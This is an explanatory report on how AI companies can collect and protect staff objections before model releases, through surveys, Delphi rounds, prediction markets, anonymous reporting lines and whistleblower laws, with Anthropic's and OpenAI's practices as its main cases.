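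The two voters told each other what they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose blue unless both voted for red. The observer then learned the true color and estimated how likely it was that each voter had been well informed. The voters were paid only according to that estimate, not for getting the color right. Some observers saw only the group's decision, some also saw each person's vote, and some could read the whole discussion too.

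| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when blue was right | Wrong decisions when red was right | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The overall increase in errors is small enough to be chance, but the increase when red was right is too large for that. Watched groups stuck with the default, blue, which helped when blue was right and led to many more errors when it wasn't.

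In some pairs, the jar was red, one voter knew it for certain, and the other had drawn a blue ball. When the observer saw only the group's decision, these pairs never got it wrong, because the poorly informed voter admitted to knowing little and followed the other. When the observer could read everything, they got it wrong 45 percent of the time. A voter who says "blue" and then votes red reveals that they weren't sure. Many therefore stuck with blue, even after hearing from someone who knew better. Of the voters who claimed to be well informed, 51 percent were lying when the chat was fully visible, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it was private.

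Something similar could easily happen before a launch. Suppose a reviewer tells the panel on Monday that the safeguards are fine, and on Thursday a tester shows an attack that gets through them. If the chief executive has read Monday's notes, admitting the mistake would hurt the reviewer's reputation, so the reviewer may instead argue that the attack is unrealistic.

When Fehrler and Hughes published the votes but kept the discussion private, 19 percent of the well-informed voters lied to their partners about the color they had seen, apparently to look better by comparison. The researchers had expected this arrangement to do no harm. Their result suggests that a company that keeps its panel's discussion private but shows each vote to the chief executive may still get dishonest discussion.

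Secrecy also makes it harder for observers to judge committee members. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) reports another experiment, in which evaluators learned considerably more about members' abilities when they could see their statements as well as the decision. An executive who never learns who said what can't find out whose warnings tend to be right. The committees also took less advantage of the chance to improve their reputations than theory predicts, so real panels may behave somewhat better than the models suggest.

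### What carries over to a release panel

People on a release panel will probably adjust what they say to whoever will read it, and junior members will probably adjust more. Evidence from the Fed and from the laboratory supports this. It also suggests that an observed panel will ask fewer questions and change its mind less, which is a loss if the point of the meeting is to find out what one tester knows.

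Whether watching a release panel favors launching or blocking a model depends on the default. In the laboratory, watched groups found it hard to leave the default because leaving it took two votes. If a model can launch only when every reviewer approves, a watched panel may block more launches, including safe ones. If the launch goes ahead unless the panel agrees to stop it, a watched panel may be less likely to stop it. A company should know which rule it uses before it decides whether to show the votes to executives. Levy's voting model predicts the opposite effect, but the experts in it don't talk to each other before voting, and members of a release panel do.

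The Fed's members were never anonymous to one another, and Greenspan heard every objection and knew who had made it both before and after 1993. After the change, strangers would also be able to read the objections five years later. The Fed therefore provides good evidence about widening the audience for named dissent, but almost none about unsigned objections. A release panel's audience is also much closer. If the prospect of publication in five years made central bankers more careful, a chief executive who reads the notes that evening may well have a larger effect on panel members.

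Unlike the voters in Zurich, people who review an AI model for dangerous capabilities usually have a stake in the right answer, and many took the job because they care about getting it right. This should make them more willing to risk looking foolish than a student whose pay depends on looking clever.

A panel may also never find out whether it was right, whereas the students learned the color of the jar at the end of each round. If a company delays a model, nobody learns what would have happened had it launched on time, so the member who asked for the delay can't show that it prevented any harm. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) analyzes committees whose members care about their reputation for expertise but where nobody ever learns whether the decision was right. It focuses on a member's reputation among fellow members. Hiding the votes from executives doesn't change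 that reputation, since the colleagues were in the room.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how anonymity can make people more likely to speak up but less likely to be believed. Suppose a witness has seen a real problem with a model. If they must give their name, they speak up with probability 0.1, and the manager believes the warning with probability 0.6. If they can stay anonymous, they speak up with probability 0.6, but the manager believes the warning with probability only 0.25.

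With one witness, we multiply the two probabilities. The warning succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if the witness is named and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if the witness is anonymous. The anonymous warning is two and a half times as likely to succeed, although most warnings fail either way.

Now suppose that five people have seen the problem and each decides independently whether to speak. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, if they must give their names, and 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, if they can stay anonymous. If the manager makes a single judgment about the problem, however many people report it, we multiply these by the same chances of being believed as before. Both results are about 0.25, so anonymity no longer has an advantage.

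But a manager might instead judge each report independently, in which case the warning fails only if all five reports fail to convince the manager. The probability that it succeeds is then 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 0.27, with names and 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56, without them.

| Who saw the problem, and how the manager judges it | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Five witnesses, one judgment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
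| Ten witnesses, one judgment | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Five witnesses, each report judged separately | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Whether to remove the name depends on how many people know about the problem, how afraid they are, and whether their anonymous reports corroborate one another. If the manager makes a single judgment about all the anonymous warnings, they succeed at most a quarter of the time, because that is how often the manager believes them. The chance that a named warning succeeds keeps rising as more people know about the problem, because only one of them has to be brave enough to give it.

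Fear matters just as much. If named witnesses spoke up with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, named warnings would do better in every row of the table. With these numbers and a single witness, named and anonymous warnings do equally well when a named witness speaks up with probability 0.25. A company that makes it safer to object openly may therefore gain more than one that adds an anonymous channel but leaves people just as afraid.

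Whether the manager treats reports separately depends largely on what is in them. The manager will probably judge five comments that the model "isn't ready" together. If one person reports that a filter fails in Portuguese, and another that the team cut a trial short after two days, the manager has two things to check and more reason to believe both. Anonymous writers should therefore describe what they saw themselves. Five people repeating the same rumor count as only one source, even if they all sound certain.

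The calculation leaves out false alarms. If people send more careless complaints when they don't have to sign them, a manager who believes only a quarter of anonymous warnings may be reasonable. The credibility of hotline reports is a separate question. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a manager believes a warning and launches anyway.

The calculation also assumes that an unsigned warning hides its author's identity. If the content would give the author away, they may be as afraid to write an unsigned comment as a signed one, and the manager still gives the unsigned one less credit. The chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, less than half the chance for a signed comment.

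## Running an anonymous survey before a release

A survey can reach employees who would never send an unsigned comment on their own initiative, because the company asks everyone. It also lets executives compare the number of objections with the number of people asked. Without a survey, they may not know whether twelve unsigned complaints came from a group of 15 people or of a thousand.

The survey count is useful only if the company asks the right people a question relevant to the decision and decides beforehand how it will respond to the answers.

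### Whom to ask, what to ask and when

The company should first list the people who know the model: testers, red-teamers, the staff who built the safeguards, and employees who have used it for more than a few hours. Surveying everyone else would mostly collect rumors. Heavy users know the model best but may also like it more than their colleagues do, so each respondent should report their usage in one of two or three broad ranges.

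Four questions are probably enough:

- Should the company release the model as planned, release it with tighter restrictions, delay it or withhold it? (People also need a way to say they don't know enough.)
- How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that a safety problem will force the company to withdraw or restrict the model within six months of launch?
- What did you see yourself that most affected your answers?
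- Is there anything about this release that you have held back and think the executives should know?

Many staff surveys ask how comfortable people feel about a launch on a scale from 1 to 5, but an executive can read an average of 3.6 as approval or as a warning. A choice between releasing and delaying the model is harder to misread. If the survey also asks how likely the company is to have to withdraw or restrict the model, the company can later check the answers against what happened. If staff give an average of 5 percent before each of 20 launches, the company should expect to withdraw or restrict about one of those models. If it has to withdraw or restrict five, its staff are too optimistic.

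The executives should see the spread of probabilities, because an average can hide the answers that matter most. If 58 people answer 2 percent and two answer 90 percent, the average is about 5 percent, even though those two may be the ones who ran the cyberattack tests.

The best time for the survey is after staff have used the model internally and the testers have written up their results, but before anyone recommends a launch. This leaves only a few days. Hospitals take much longer. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, guidance for health services in New South Wales, suggests four weeks to set up a staff survey and another six to ten to run it and report the results, though it says services that have run such surveys before may need less time. An AI company can do the preparation once, keep the survey open for two or three working days and use the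 same questions for every model, which also lets it compare launches.

Someone outside the release team should run the survey and keep the raw answers. The same summary should go at the same time to the people who decide on the release and to the body that oversees them, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Otherwise an executive who wants to launch can soften the summary before the overseers see it. After the decision, staff should see the totals and what the executives did about them. This matters most to employees who keep quiet because they think objecting is pointless.

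### What a result should trigger

If a company waits for the results before deciding what they mean, somebody will always find a reason why 20 percent opposition is low. It could adopt rules like these, in which the thresholds are only illustrative:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 80 percent of those asked reply | The survey stays open for another day, and the summary gives a range as well as a percentage. |
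| Someone describes a specific fault that nobody has fixed | A tester outside the release team checks it before launch. |
| At least 15 percent of replies favor delaying or withholding the model | The executives answer the main reasons in writing. |
| At least half of the testers and red-teamers favor delaying or withholding it | The oversight body reviews the decision before launch. |

None of these rules gives staff a veto. Most respondents know less than the people who ran the tests, and a majority can be wrong. Some employees may oppose a release just to force a written answer, but writing one takes the executives only an afternoon.

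People who don't reply make any percentage from the survey hard to interpret. Suppose the company asks 90 people, 60 reply, and 12 of those, or 20 percent, oppose the release. Among all 90, the number opposed could be anywhere from 12 (13 percent), if the other 30 all support the release, to 42 (47 percent), if they all oppose it. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't reply, here a third. If 81 people had replied and 16 had opposed the release, the range would be 18 to 28 percent.

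The usual margin of error doesn't cover this problem, because it holds only if the silent people resemble the rest. An employee who thinks objecting is futile may well think answering a survey is futile too. If the 30 silent people opposed the release at twice the rate of those who replied, total opposition would be 24 of 90, or 27 percent. One rough check is to compare the replies that arrived before the reminder with those that arrived after it. If the people who replied late are more hostile to the release, those who never replied probably are too.

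### How results can reveal who answered

Even if the company collects the answers anonymously, its report can reveal how individuals answered. Suppose 18 people in a safety department reply and five oppose the release. The company publishes these totals and the results for the cyber team (eight replies, one opposed) and the safeguards team (seven replies, one opposed), but hides the biology team's results because only three people replied. By subtracting the published team results from the totals, readers can work out that all three biology team members who replied oppose the release.

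If a company withholds one team's survey results but publishes those of the other teams and the whole department, readers can work out the missing results by subtraction. Withholding a second team's results, or publishing only the department's total, prevents this. A unanimous result reveals how everyone on a team answered, whatever the team's size, so a company can report it as "more than 80 percent".

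But these precautions also keep the executives from learning the most important fact, that the people who ran the biology tests all think the model should wait. A survey is a poor way to convey what three specialists know, and is better for finding out whether a worry is widespread. The specialists need a way to object in confidence or under their own names.

Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even when the company can link their answers to their names. In one version, each person rolls a die in private before answering whether they oppose the release. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", and everyone else tells the truth. The company then can't be sure whether a person who said "yes" opposes the release.

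Suppose 60 people take part and 24 answer "yes". On average, ten of the 60 will have rolled a 1, ten will have rolled a 6, and 40 will have answered truthfully. Subtracting the ten forced "yes" answers leaves about 14 opponents among the 40 truthful answers, or 35 percent. In general, if *p* is the true share of opponents, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)*p*. Setting this to 24/60 gives *p* = 0.35.

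The random answers make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ÷ (4/6), or about 9.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 54 percent. If people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be about 6.2 points, so the die version needs around 2.4 times as many people for the same precision.

It also protects people less than it seems to. If 21 of the 60 people oppose the release, on average 17.5 of them will say "yes", along with 6.5 of the others. A manager who sees that a particular person answered "yes" can therefore raise the estimated chance that this person is an opponent from 35 to 73 percent. Nervous people may also refuse to say "yes" when they roll a 1, which makes opposition look smaller than it is. For most releases, a company would do better to have a trusted outsider host an ordinary survey.

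### Anthropic's surveys of its own researchers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from staff surveys that informed its decisions about new models. The surveys asked researchers whether a model could replace an entry-level colleague, not whether the company should release it. A "yes" mattered because the policy that applied to the first two of these models set a requirement for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

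| Model | Staff asked | Answers | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None said it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Compared them with a rule set in advance |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider mix of roles | At first, two said it could already replace a junior researcher, three said this was likely within three months, and 11 said unlikely | Questioned the five again, reported 0 of 16, and relied mainly on that result |
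| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One said it already could, and four gave it a 50 percent chance within three months | Treated them as supporting evidence |

The Opus 4.5 survey had the best rule. Participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic had decided to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. The median estimate was 100 percent, or about twofold. Anthropic warned that the thresholds were likely to change and said it would also consider participants' comments.

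For its survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no threshold in advance, but it expected "many affirmative responses" from across the company if the model could replace junior researchers. It also stopped recruiting mainly heavy users, because their work might happen to be easy to automate, although it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it fell short. The company wrote that its determination "rests primarily" on the survey.

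Several of the five people who said "already" or "likely" had given other answers that didn't fit, for example that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. So whoever ran the survey could identify these respondents. Anthropic did not say whether the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), for whom it ran the survey, also knew their names.

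Checking a confused answer is sensible, but Anthropic described no similar check on the 11 people who had said "unlikely", and some of them may have misread the question too. Checking only one side's answers can lower that side's count but can't raise it. Suppose that four of 16 people truly think a model could replace a junior researcher, and that a quarter of those four and a quarter of the other 12 misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people will say "yes", and three of them will mean it. If the company questions only those six, it will count three people, one fewer than the true number.

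The system card at least gave the original answers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report left them out and wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It also disclosed that participants based their views partly on using earlier versions of the model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that even the final count was wrong, because one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report 15 people below 50 percent and one who gave no direct answer, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

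METR's more serious criticism was of the answer options. The lowest, "unlikely", meant any chance below 50 percent, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. Respondents also read in the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option below 1 percent or a free choice of percentage. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

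In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi made a similar point about the 50 percent cutoff, arguing that a company that must rule out a danger cannot do so by finding that its staff think it less likely than not. He also asked whether the follow-up might have been a reminder of how important it was not to answer "yes". He quoted Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called relying on the survey "crazy" and thought it broke the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Zvi still thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose.

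Anthropic had conceded some of this in the system card, where it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a step that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold. That is a real precaution, but Anthropic attributed it to its general uncertainty, so outsiders can't tell how much the five answers contributed.

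The next survey, for Mythos Preview, produced almost the same share of worrying answers, five of 18. This time Anthropic left the answers as they were, although it suspected that "a clarifying dialogue" would have reduced the number. METR had sent Anthropic its draft criticisms in late March, which may have influenced this decision. Anthropic gave the survey less weight and relied mainly on the RSO's judgment, based on watching the model at work and talking to employees. It described the survey results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for a junior researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos* that this was the wrong test, because the results would also be consistent with the model being a replacement.

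Staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average as they were without AI. The rule for Opus 4.5 had required the median to be below three times. The two measures aren't quite the same, and Anthropic had changed its threshold by then, but the comparison shows why a company should keep the same rule from one model to the next or explain why it is dropping the rule.

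Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, does not list surveys among the grounds for the same determination. The most important ground is that the company had used the model extensively and found it far from able to replace its researchers. To support this, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. Anthropic gave the same main reason for Claude Mythos 5.1 and added a test based on real problems its engineers had solved. Better tests are welcome, but the surveys, though flawed, at least let outsiders see that about three in ten respondents disagreed.

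### Surveys about speaking up

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) mentions a different kind of anonymous staff survey. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives example indicators. One is anonymous survey results showing that "staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Others are that staff use internal reporting channels and that the company acts on the reports.

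This wording does not require a company to survey its staff before each release, or at all, and it does not mention whether staff think a model is ready. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company could get excellent results on this indicator and then release a model that most of its testers opposed. Still, a company that already surveys its staff for the Code could add questions about the latest release with little extra work.

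The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, runs a survey of this kind for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up, which channels they know of and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies, and its survey page has no results.

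The survey shows how hard it is to promise anonymity and also keep out impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device on a private network. To check that they work at these companies, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory data. It says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. The monitoring may be harmless, but an anxious employee will notice the contradiction. An employer can do both more easily by giving everyone on its list a single-use link, as long as it keeps no record of who got which one.

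### The case against asking anonymously

Detert and Burris (2016), in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?*, argued that anonymous feedback can make the underlying problem worse. By offering anonymity, a company implies that speaking openly is dangerous. Managers who dislike what they read may try to work out who wrote it. The company may also be unable to investigate a specific complaint without details that would identify who made it. Detert and Burris would rather have managers ask for views often and informally, and show what they did in response.

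The last of these objections is the strongest for a model release. The survey can reduce this problem by letting respondents leave a contact address with the outsider who hosts the survey.

The objection about fear is less convincing where employees are already afraid, because they know that speaking openly is risky, and an executive who waits for trust to develop will release several models in the meantime. But a company that has run anonymous surveys for years and still hears no open dissent should take Detert and Burris seriously. Each survey could ask whether respondents would have given the same answers under their own names. If the share who say "yes" doesn't rise from one release to the next, the survey has become a substitute for reducing employees' fear.

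### Repeated rounds and prediction markets

An ordinary survey collects opinions once, so nobody can respond to anyone else's reasons. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds more rounds. Experts give their estimates anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their estimates. In an early experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end.

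However, agreement doesn't show that a group is accurate, because people may move toward the middle just because others are there. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed studies that compared the method with alternatives. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties.

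The Delphi method would have suited Anthropic's problem with Opus 4.6. All 16 respondents, not just five, would have seen a clarified question and one another's reasons, then answered again without anyone knowing who had changed their mind. Two rounds among a dozen testers could fit into two or three days. The company should keep the first-round answers because they show how much people disagreed before seeing their colleagues' views.

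In a company prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. If a contract pays $1 when the company withdraws a model within 90 days of launch and trades at 12 cents, the traders put the chance of withdrawal at about 12 percent. Unlike a survey, a market rewards people for being right, and those who know more can bet more.

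In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The markets forecast better than the companies' experts, with up to 25 percent lower mean squared error. But prices at Google were too optimistic, which made them less useful as an early warning of a bad launch. The biases generally shrank as traders gained experience.

Those markets mostly concerned sales, deadlines and similar matters, where everyone soon learned the result. A market on a model release works less well. If the company delays the model because of a low price, the event can no longer happen as described and the organizers have to cancel the bets. Nobody can usefully bet on a catastrophe that would make the winnings worthless. A trader who has bet on a withdrawal profits if the launch goes badly, and so has a reason to keep a fault secret until they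 have finished buying. A market may be useful for narrower questions, such as whether outside testers will get past a filter within a week, but executives see only the price, not the traders' reasons.

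## Setting up an anonymous or confidential reporting line

A survey lets employees object only when the company decides to run one, whereas a reporting line is always open.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking for better ways to report concerns anonymously or confidentially. They argued that confidentiality agreements let insiders take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Whistleblower laws gave them little help, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

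They asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- let staff criticize openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing employees who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

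Companies and governments have since met some of these requests. Shortly before the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both companies have anonymous reporting lines, and California and the European Union have passed laws that help people who report to regulators.

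The request for an independent expert organization has led to less change. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. This can help an employee decide whether a concern is sound, but someone still has to raise it with the company. OpenAI has hardly changed its position on public disclosure, and its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

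### What a reporting line can carry

Companies mostly use reporting lines for fraud, harassment and similar misconduct. An employee claims that somebody broke a rule, and an investigator checks the claim against records and interviews the people involved. This procedure suits some objections to a model release well but hardly suits others.

| Concern | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|
| The team skipped a test that the company's framework requires. | Compare the framework with the test records. |
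| The safety report gives a better result than the logs do. | Compare the two documents. |
| A manager told a tester to leave out a finding. | Read the messages and interview both people. |
| The team ran the biology trial for too short a time. | Check whether any rule sets a minimum length. If none does, ask an expert. |
| The model's benefits don't justify its risks. | Confirm that the right people considered the question. |

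Much of the honest disagreement before a launch falls in the last two rows. If an employee reports that a permitted release is unwise, the investigator will probably find that nobody broke a rule. An executive may then treat that finding as evidence that the release is safe, which leaves the objector worse off. The company should tell staff plainly that this kind of reporting line is for checking factual claims, and give them another way to raise judgments.

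A reporting line can do less when a company's commitments are vague, so loosening them weakens the line even if the line itself doesn't change. Anthropic has committed to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so anyone can report a breach if only 50 receive a report. But since February 2026 its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has treated many safety targets as public goals, which are "not hard commitments". Anthropic has also said that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so an employee who thinks a model falls short of them has no breach to report.

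### How Anthropic's line works

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach of the RSP can report it on an outside platform run by NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. One employee has said that the page also opens on personal devices and that people can use it after they leave the company. The reporter describes the problem, attaches any documents and receives a random password. They can use it to log in later, add information and exchange messages with the recipient, who doesn't learn who they are unless they choose to say. This lets the reporter answer questions, which the writer of an unsigned survey comment can't do. The reporter has to log in again to see those questions, so the platform should show them when to come back.

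Under the whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the RSO went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, lets staff send a report to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

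The RSO approves releases under the RSP, so a report that a release broke the policy is often about something the RSO approved. Anthropic has not specified whether such a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", and Anthropic should assume that it does. The RSP also has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final determination together with the RSO. The rules also allow a board member who is close to management to receive reports about the RSO. Daniela Amodei, who was president and a director in December 2025, is the chief executive's sister. An independent director or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better recipient for reports about the RSO or the chief executive.

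Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

The quarterly update lets directors see how many complaints management has rejected, but it is too slow to affect most launches. Anthropic has not committed to telling the board or delaying the release if a tester files a report a week before launch and the investigation is still running on launch day.

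AIWI's main criticism is that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Policies that Anthropic had not published cover breaches of the law and other misconduct. AIWI also found it unclear how far research partners and contractors could use the line, but it credited Anthropic with being the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. Publishing regular figures on how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous and how many lead to action would let outsiders see the results of that monitoring.

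### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024 and that October became the first frontier AI company to publish its reporting policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's early channels ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January 2026, puts a Compliance team in charge instead. Like Anthropic's platform, the line allows two-way messaging, and OpenAI says it can't see metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

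OpenAI's policy covers much more than Anthropic's, but it has separate processes for misconduct and safety concerns. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and usually updates the reporter within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to check whether anyone has punished them.

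When OpenAI receives an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to top executives, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it, but Compliance will tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended.

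This is a sensible way to get a concern to executives who never received it, but it would do much less for an employee whom they have already heard and overruled. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed top executives about weak monitoring in 2026 had already reached the right people, so Compliance could have closed their case without ever deciding whether the monitoring was good enough. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for a reporter to appeal, or to go directly to the SSC after an unsatisfactory answer. It also found it unclear how independent the Compliance team is from executives.

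The boundary between the two tracks creates a worse problem. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern, but a breach of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional or also breaks the law. To get a formal investigation, a tester who discovers that the team skipped a required test may therefore have to accuse a colleague of skipping it on purpose. Most testers won't want to do that, and many such mistakes are accidents. OpenAI could easily fix this by investigating any alleged breach of the framework without asking whose fault it was.

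Other companies are harder to assess. In the company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but had not made it public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. As of January 2026, AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. An unpublished policy could still be good, but an employee can't get an outside lawyer's view of it without sharing an internal document.

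### The law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. Under the whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

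The exception for accused executives is broader than Anthropic's rule because it also covers the chief executive. But the sharing requirement means executives may read the reporter's own words. An employee who was one of three people to run a test should write the report assuming that the chief executive will see it and may guess who wrote it.

SB 53 also lets employees report some broken promises, which is probably its most useful feature for someone who objects to a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken these rules and tells the authorities. So if a company commits to a test in its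 framework and then skips it, an employee can report a violation of state law, even though no law requires that particular test.

The protection is much narrower if the company has broken no law. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and courts may have to decide which employees qualify. Contractors, whom companies often hire as red-teamers, have no protection. The danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

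An employee also needs stronger grounds to be protected from retaliation than to use the line. They may use the anonymous process if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but to have a claim under this section if someone retaliates, they need "reasonable cause" for that belief. An honest tester with thin evidence, such as the one who thinks the trials were too short, could therefore use the line properly, lose their anonymity and not be protected by the section.

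Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. However, a child-safety concern may well fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee.

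New York's frontier AI law, unlike California's, has no section against retaliation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had one, but the amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, leaves it out, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027. New York employees still have some protection because the state's general whistleblower law covers serious dangers to public health and safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this law also covers contractors and doesn't require a danger to threaten 50 people. It may therefore protect some objectors better than California's special rule.

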